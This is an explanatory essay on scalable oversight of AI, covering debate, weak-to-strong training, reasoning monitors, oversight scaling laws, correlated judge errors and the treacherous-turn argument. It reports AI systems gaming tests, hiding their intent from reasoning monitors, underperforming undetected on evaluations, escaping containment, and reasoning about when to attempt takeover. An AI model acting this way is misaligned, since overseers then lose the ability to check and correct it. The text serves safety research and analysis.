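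Most people who use AI have no second model arguing the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, although an ordinary assistant is not told to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

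Irving and colleagues proposed training models to win debates, but all these experiments asked models to debate without that training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model using the verdicts of a weaker judge that stayed fixed throughout, and reports less reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was for. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

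### Arguments that nobody can check

A deeper theoretical problem with debate is that the debater challenging a false answer may not know where the error is. In the primes example, Bob won because he knew which half of the range Alice had counted wrongly. Suppose he cannot count the primes either, and each time only one half is wrong. He then has to guess which half to challenge. If he ever picks the half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it honestly and win, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

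This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a dishonest debater who divides a question into many parts and answers all but one correctly, in a way that leaves neither debater feasibly able to find the wrong answer. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show why. The judge can't simply side with him, because he could make the same complaint about a long, sound argument. Making both debaters more capable would not necessarily help, since Alice could then construct an argument that is harder to check.

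Under the proposed remedy, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be right, instead of having to find the mistake. If the argument has 100 parts and one is wrong, he might give each part a 99% chance. Alice needs all 100 to be right, so these estimates leave her conclusion in serious doubt. To defend it, she would have to show that a particular estimate was too low, but she does not know where the mistake is either. The 2025 paper proves that Bob can efficiently produce estimates that Alice cannot tell apart from the correct answers.

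The proof relies on stability assumptions, which roughly require that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Many mathematical arguments lack this stability, since one false step can ruin a whole proof. The result shows that honest debaters are not always helpless against such arguments, but it doesn't show that human judges and actual AI systems would meet its conditions.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

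Another approach accepts that the overseer will make mistakes and hopes that the stronger system will not copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small model in the place of human supervisors:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
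3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's answers, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the large model has recovered half of the 30-point gap. If it had copied the small model's answers exactly, including the mistakes, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

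On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about half the performance gap between that weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. GPT-4 had presumably learned most of what it needed during pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

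Results were worse elsewhere. In chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor. Moving up through models of intermediate size helped with chess but made little or no difference on the other tasks. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably be inadequate for superhuman models without new techniques.

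This method can work despite a large capability gap if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn. If a supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, the strong model may still learn the true rule, because the mistakes follow no pattern. If the supervisor instead approves every answer that sounds confident, the model can easily learn to sound confident. Human mistakes may be especially easy to learn, since models train on so much human writing. Burns and colleagues also warn that their models had trained on many human-level answers before the experiment, and that superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out.

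Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that this kind of training is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and by fitting the strong model too closely to the weak model's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. Outside those assumptions, disagreement could equally mean that the strong model has learned something wrong. *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)*, a textbook chapter, notes that someone still has to verify that the training worked, which requires a more reliable source of answers than the weak model.

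### Testing non-experts against experts

Researchers can test oversight methods, including debate, before people have to rely on them. They choose tasks on which a model outperforms ordinary people but not experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed this arrangement in 2021 and called it sandwiching.

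Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version in which people could chat freely with an unreliable model. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other gave people only five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Known correct answers replaced the experts' grading.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
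|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

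The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if they were supervising a system on questions nobody had answered yet. The most serious problem was overconfidence. On the exam questions, when the participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues do not think the technique would be good enough for more capable systems.

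Sandwiching requires a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. Once a system surpasses the best experts, nobody can grade the non-experts' work, except on tasks such as factorisation where anyone can check the answer. On other tasks, people would have to rely on a method without testing it, even if it had passed every earlier test.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

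Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. By reading it, a weaker overseer may discover an intention that would be hard to infer from the finished work. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks. GPT-4o was far better at catching the model cheating on the tests when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

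Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what determines the model's behaviour, and it often doesn't. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Training can make the problem worse. When Baker's team penalised a model for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to leave out the intention and went on cheating.

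Greater capability could make written reasoning either more or less useful to an overseer. A child may have to write out the steps to multiply 27 by 14, while a practised adult can do it mentally. Similarly, a more capable model may need to write down less of its work, leaving less for an overseer to read. On harder tasks it may still have to write a lot, which makes a plan harder to hide. But it may also write in a way the overseer can't follow, or detect that its reasoning is being read.

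In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning that an overseer could learn less from it about the model's behaviour. This was OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and the reasoning could still be useful to an overseer. One model is also not enough to show that greater capability was the cause, because developers also change their training methods between models. Even so, a monitor that worked well on an earlier model's reasoning could miss more when it reads Astra's.

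## How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

Most experiments on oversight pair a few judges with a few stronger models. They can show that a method helped at one size of gap, but give little idea of how quickly it would fail as the gap widened. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this by having language models of widely varying ability compete in simulated oversight tasks. In each contest, one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it. The paper then rates the models the way chess federations rate players.

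### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a score, taken from chess, whose difference between two players predicts how often each wins. Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The number 400 is a chess convention. An overseer 400 points behind wins about one contest in eleven, since p = 1/(1 + 10).

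| Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 800 higher | 99% |
| 400 higher | 91% |
| 200 higher | 76% |
| equal | 50% |
| 200 lower | 24% |
| 400 lower | 9% |
| 800 lower | 1% |

Under this formula, the overseer's chance of winning a single contest never drops abruptly as the rating gap grows. It changes fastest when the ratings are equal, and even there one rating point shifts it by only about 0.14 percentage points. That smoothness comes from the formula, so the study can't confirm the premise that small gains in capability bring small losses of control. The ratings also measure skill at one task, and a small gain in general ability could bring a large gain in that skill.

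### How skill depends on general ability

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as the overseen system. They compared both with the model's general ability, measured roughly by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expected skill to stay flat at first as ability increases, then rise, then level off. A slightly cleverer toddler is no better at chess than another toddler, because neither can play. Above some minimum, more ability brings more skill. Eventually a player may play perfectly, as most adults do at noughts and crosses, and extra ability stops helping.

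Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern well.

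The upper plateau suggests that oversight can carry over on some tasks. If an overseer has already reached the ceiling of a task, the same method should work however capable the overseen system becomes. Even a superintelligence can't beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, for example, and a computer can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the two factors.

On the rising part of the line, success depends on how much skill each side gains from general ability. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a system's skill at getting bad work approved, but only half a point to an overseer's skill at catching it. Suppose also that when both have a general rating of 1200, the overseer's skill is 100 points higher than the system's. The overseer would then win half the time against a system with a general rating of 1300.

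If both improve by 400 points, to 1600 and 1700, the capability gap is still 100 points. But the overseer gains only 200 points of skill at the task while the system gains 400, so the overseer is now 200 points behind and wins only 24% of the time. Developers who improve their overseers as fast as their systems can still see oversight get worse if the task rewards added capability more on the system's side.

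### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used four games as simplified versions of real oversight:

- In Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and removes another player each night. Five villagers, who act as the overseers, discuss who it might be and vote each day to remove a suspect.
- In Debate, the overseer judges a three-round debate between two models.
- In Backdoor Code, a model tries to put a hidden flaw into a program, and the overseer says whether the program contains one.
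- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while the overseer plays the company's monitor. Both submit plans for five simulated months, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped.

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. On Chatbot Arena, a gap that size means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

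| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses will pick the right side half the time. The success rates for the other games are far lower, but a random player almost never wins those. The judges improved on three of the four question sets that the researchers tried, while on the fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

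An overseer needs a good starting position as well as a good rate of improvement. In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from ability than its opponent did, yet its estimated success rates were low even in those games. In Wargames, stronger models were hardly any better at escaping than weaker ones, so the overseer's low success rate presumably reflects how far behind the weaker overseers already were. The same narrator judged every game, however, and may have given no credit to plans too clever for it to appreciate.

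Backdoor Code is the most worrying game, because the overseen side gained much more from ability than the overseer did. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they did not hide their flaws any better, so their advantage might level off once nearly every attempt produces a working flaw. Even the strongest models tested did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10% depends on the lines continuing to rise beyond the range of models tested.

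### Nested oversight

The estimates in the table already include help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Shah and colleagues call this form of stepwise transfer "bootstrapping". Engels and colleagues assume that the whole chain fails if any step fails, so they multiply the steps' chances of success together. For each game and gap, they use the number of steps that gives the best result.

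Their model is easiest to follow when skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, *n* the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage in skill over an equally able opponent. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

p(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/*n* − A)/400))]^*n*.

If the capability gap is 400 points and the overseer has an advantage of 400, the two cancel out in a single step and the overseer wins half the time. With two steps, each system is only 200 points more capable than its overseer, so the advantage puts each overseer 200 points ahead and it wins 76% of the time. The chance that both succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. With four steps, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

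Without the advantage, the same division into steps makes matters worse.

| Steps | Each step, 400-point advantage | Whole chain | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 44% | 0.03% |

Dividing a capability gap into smaller steps makes each contest easier for the overseer, but the overseer must win more of them. This helps only when the task itself favours the overseer. Without that advantage, even the smallest step succeeds only about half the time, so a long chain will almost certainly fail. For a 400-point gap, two steps are better than one only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points.

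This is a serious problem for anyone who expects methods to carry over because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. A slightly more capable system is easier to oversee than a much more capable one, but a developer has to succeed with every system in the chain. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time across the same 400-point gap, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,120 points, enough that it would lose to an equally capable system only about once in 600 contests.

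Even a 99% success rate would be low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States expects nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They also calculate that if developers repeatedly run an oversight process with a 1% chance of failure each month, and any failure is permanent, the chance of having lost control reaches one half after about 69 months.

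The best number of steps depends on the game. When the task strongly favours the overseer and the slopes are equal, the best number for a gap of D points is about D × ln(10)/400, which gives two or three steps for a gap of 400 points and eight or nine for 1,500. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for medium gaps. A single step is best for larger gaps, because the overseen systems' skill eventually overtakes the overseers' and every further contest favours the system being overseen.

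The calculation also assumes that beating a system makes it trustworthy. In the games, winning meant catching a liar, finding a flaw or preventing an escape, none of which makes the losing model a reliable overseer for the next one. Developers would still have to correct the system's aims after catching it. Engels and colleagues tested only single contests.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

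The opponents in these games were ordinary models told to cheat, hide or escape. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. Models that had practised defeating a particular overseer might do much better. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable checks, warns that a checker can be good at spotting ordinary mistakes and still fail against a system that searches for answers it will wrongly accept. Learned judges are often vulnerable to such a search, while a program that checks formal proofs resists it.

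Chatbot Arena is also a doubtful measure of general ability, even if a single scale exists. Its voters choose the answers they like, which may depend on tone as well as intelligence. Humans have no Arena rating, although the first overseer in the chain would have to be human, so nobody can use these results to calculate the gap between a human and a superintelligence.

The narrow range of the data is a more definite problem. The 14 models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. Every estimate for a 400-point gap therefore extends straight lines past the tested models and assumes that neither side's skill levels off. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind today's leaders. The percentages are best read as a demonstration of how such an estimate could work. The lesson about small steps is more secure because it follows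 from the arithmetic.

### Honest mistakes by stronger models

Later research has approached the question in other ways. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study for its work on the capability gap but offers a different oversight method instead of repeating the games. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to a rival result in *Variation in Verification* because they varied the ability of both the models answering questions and those checking the answers, though they did not ask any model to deceive.

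One study used 15 models both to answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and to check the answers. Checkers caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when the answering model was more capable. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Under the Elo formula, that drop is equivalent to losing about 400 rating points.

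Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models tend to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the checker sees nothing odd. This seems to conflict with Backdoor Code, where stronger models' flaws were no harder to detect. The difference may be that those models were clumsily trying to hide a flaw they knew about, while an honest mistake comes with an argument that convinced the model itself.

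More capable checkers were better overall, but the benefit depended on how hard the problem was. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely improved. Closing the capability gap may therefore help least with difficult work, which is the work people most need help checking.

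*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence about the overseer's starting advantage. It tested three models on checking their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have scored only as high as the share written correctly, so the models must have caught some errors. Since each model was checking its equal, the task seems to favour the overseer, as nested oversight requires. But the result covers mathematics, where steps are unusually easy to define and mark.

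### Errors that overseers share

The calculation for nested oversight also treats the steps as independent, but dependence between them could help. In the two-step example with a 400-point advantage, the chain's chance of success would rise from 58% to 76% if the steps always succeeded or failed together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either better or worse. Shared errors do more harm within a step, where an overseer may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

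Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the score counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

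Researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

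Differences between models also helped with the training method that Burns and colleagues tested, in which a strong model learns from a weak one's imperfect labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the strong model improved more when the two made different mistakes. Training sometimes gave the strong model information that only the weak one had.

Their most troubling result is that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which they found by comparing 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and doesn't show what causes the similarity. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate study of more than 350 models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they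 chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also graded other models using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A weaker overseer can therefore approve mistakes it shares and reject correct work on problems it would have got wrong.

Developers might try to make each step safer by using several overseers, but shared errors limit how much that helps. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On one standard test, each judged 91% to 93% of cases correctly. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated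 and 1 means identical. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation).

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. A larger panel does little better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

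*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) finds the same weakness in adding more checks in sequence, based on a theoretical analysis tested on simulated data. Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong, and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong, because the errors that survive the early checks are the most likely to pass the later ones. If all the checkers always miss the same kind of error, adding more checks will not remove it.

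Adding layers of overseers doesn't solve the problem either. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous judge passes on, later judges can't recover information that an earlier one left out. They would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of the sources the system consulted.

These findings complicate the choice of step size in nested oversight. A small step gives the overseer a better chance under the Elo formula, but it also pairs models of similar ability, and among capable models such pairs tend to share the most errors. The two models may well come from the same developer too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families all favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

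A much weaker overseer judges more independently but is wrong more often. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. The three most accurate models did better on their own, at 93.3%, even though they shared many errors.

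## Whether methods can be tested and repaired at each step

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that safety methods with hidden flaws could still keep people safe as AI becomes much more capable, if developers find and fix each flaw in time. Doing so requires tests that reveal the flaws, a next system similar enough to the tested one for the results to apply, and developers with the time and will to make repairs.

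### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that tests will reveal the failure. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, he imagines that driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, where its behaviour becomes more reassuring as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

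Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The main version of his argument has five steps:

1. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend and would not accept.
2. It understands that they would shut it down or change it if they found out.
3. While it is weak, it can therefore serve its goal best by cooperating.
4. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at cooperating, so its test results improve.
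5. Once it is strong enough to win, it can serve its goal better by acting against people, and it does so without warning.

If the first four steps are right, a treacherous system can do as well in testing as a well-aligned one, as the Schemers do in Cotra's story. The argument shows that good behaviour is weak evidence against treachery, but not that training will produce a treacherous system.

Bostrom also describes less obvious versions. A system might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to give the same goal to its successor. It might even malfunction in a way that taught them a false lesson and led them to trust the next system more. In another version, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for years it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain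 would work better. A test for deception would have found nothing before then, because the system was not yet deceiving anyone.

How much warning people get depends on how patient the system is. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed attempt is worth 0, and waiting is worth *w*. The system will act once its chance of success exceeds *w*. If it expects developers to replace it soon with a system that has different aims, *w* might be only 0.1. It would act with little more than a 10% chance of success. About nine in ten such attempts would fail, giving people a clear warning. If it expects its successors to share its aims and eventually succeed, *w* might be 0.95, and it would wait until it was almost certain to succeed.

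### The argument that developers get only one chance

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no amount of earlier testing removes the need to succeed on the first real attempt. They divide AI development into "Before", when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and "After", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to hold After, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Participants in the discussion beneath *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quote the book and its online supplement.

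The supplement compares this to deciding whether to make a colleague called Bob dictator of a country. Someone might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead try to convince an AI system that it has a real opportunity to take over, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that interpreting the result requires a theory of how the system thinks, and that nobody can test that theory in a situation where the system really could take over. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time under conditions they could not reproduce beforehand, as with some space probes, but they argue that those engineers had strong theories of what they were building, which AI developers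 lack.

Even gradual progress would eventually produce the first system that could win, so this argument does not require a sudden jump in capability.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, gives the most developed reply in the discussion. He points out that there will be many generations of Bobs, which will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps later run a town and a province. People would get no warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is very unlikely. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, so people would see increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone.

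Barak doesn't claim that this will be enough. He accepts that people might explain the failures away, in which case they would have "had many shots and missed them all". His critics answer that the first test against a system able to take over matters more than the earlier ones. Developers might improve their monitoring after every failure, but they wouldn't know whether it could stop such a system until they had one. One participant also imagines that all systems above some level of capability can reliably hide their aims, while only much more capable ones could take over. Developers could then study only the systems that hide their aims badly, and what they learned might not apply to the rest.

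Another commenter notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions don't make failure likely unless they differ in a way that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that methods must eventually work in a situation nobody can safely test, but this doesn't establish how likely they are to fail there. Barak's long series of models makes success more plausible if the failures people see resemble the ones they need to prevent.

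The containment failures of 2026 partly support him. They were visible, and they grew from an unauthorised post on GitHub to a break-in at another company. But people can't tell from the failures they discovered how many others they missed. Repairs were also unreliable, since OpenAI's agents soon got out again.

Participants in the discussion also disagree about what counts as a successful repair. One wants models to almost never fail current safety tests before developers go further. Another worries that researchers with this goal will treat every fall in the failure rate as progress, even though the model may only have become better at recognising tests.

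### Models that recognise tests

Barak co-wrote a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding what they had done. They then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common.

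To see why this matters, suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

rate in tests = share of tests not recognised × rate when the model thinks the situation is real.

If the measured rate is 0.4%, the rate in real use could be much higher.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate when it thinks the situation is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
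| 99% | 40% |

These figures illustrate the problem and are not estimates for o3. The study did not show that awareness explained the whole improvement, and the training may well have made the model more honest in real use too.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability more directly by asking models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not that they consider the question on their own. The same year, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it recognised a test, and the model sometimes behaved worse.

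By September 2026, OpenAI had evidence that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this when testers pushed it to evade its monitors, and that it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

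One of those tests shows how hard such results are to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very difficult security tasks alongside "honeypots", tempting targets that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have left them alone because it was better aligned, or because it recognised them as honeypots. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' programming work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That smaller improvement may be a better guide to normal use, because a model is less likely to take ordinary work for a test.

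Many tests are artificial, and a capable model can be expected to notice, so evaluation awareness is not evidence that a model has a secret plan. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it took real targets for simulated ones. A model that makes this mistake may do harm without any intent to deceive.

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real use, as OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. This requires deploying the model on a limited basis before anyone knows how it will fail, which is sensible when the failures are ones people can survive.

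### Whether developers can measure the size of a step

Barak's optimism depends on each model being a modest advance on the last. To support this, he points to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. He took it to be roughly quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had been doubling about every three months since 2024.

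The doubling time matters because capability keeps rising while people find and repair a fault. If a repair takes *t* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during the repair. Over five months, it would grow about 1.8 times if it doubled every six months and about 3.2 times if it doubled every three. Capability can also rise before anyone knows a repair is needed. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its 2026 break-ins, long enough for the leading models' time horizon to double at the faster rate.

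Developers may also be unable to tell how large the latest step in capability was. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models reached that range in the first half of 2026. If one model could complete 20-hour tasks and its successor 60-hour tasks, both might get almost full marks on a test with few tasks that long. A developer who had promised to advance only in small steps could therefore take a large one without knowing it.

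OpenAI ran into this limit when it assessed Astra's ability to attack software. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, which left no room to measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. That gave a clearer comparison with Sol, but each problem counts for five percentage points. New tests take time to build, and models may soon become too capable for those too, as they did for AISI's hardest network simulation.

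Defences could keep up if AI systems did most of the work of building and testing them. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to do most security work soon, which would let its safeguards improve along with the models. By November it was using teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This avoids relying on testers who are less capable than the system they are trying to contain. But it works only if the models try their hardest to get out, and Astra can underperform undetected, so a failed attack is not conclusive evidence that the barrier is strong.

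### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Even if developers can't be sure how large the next step will be, they can decide in advance which abilities should make them stop and add safeguards. In 2023 METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, in which a company commits to keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. They typically name dangerous capabilities, require tests for them, and set out what the company must do if a model has them.

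OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In cybersecurity, the framework's "Critical" level is above "High". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

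OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later. The move from High to Critical took about seven months, but there were less than four weeks for the strengthened safeguards between the August warning and the release.

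In those weeks and the weeks just before, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It also isolated models more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimated used additional computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the monitored work. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

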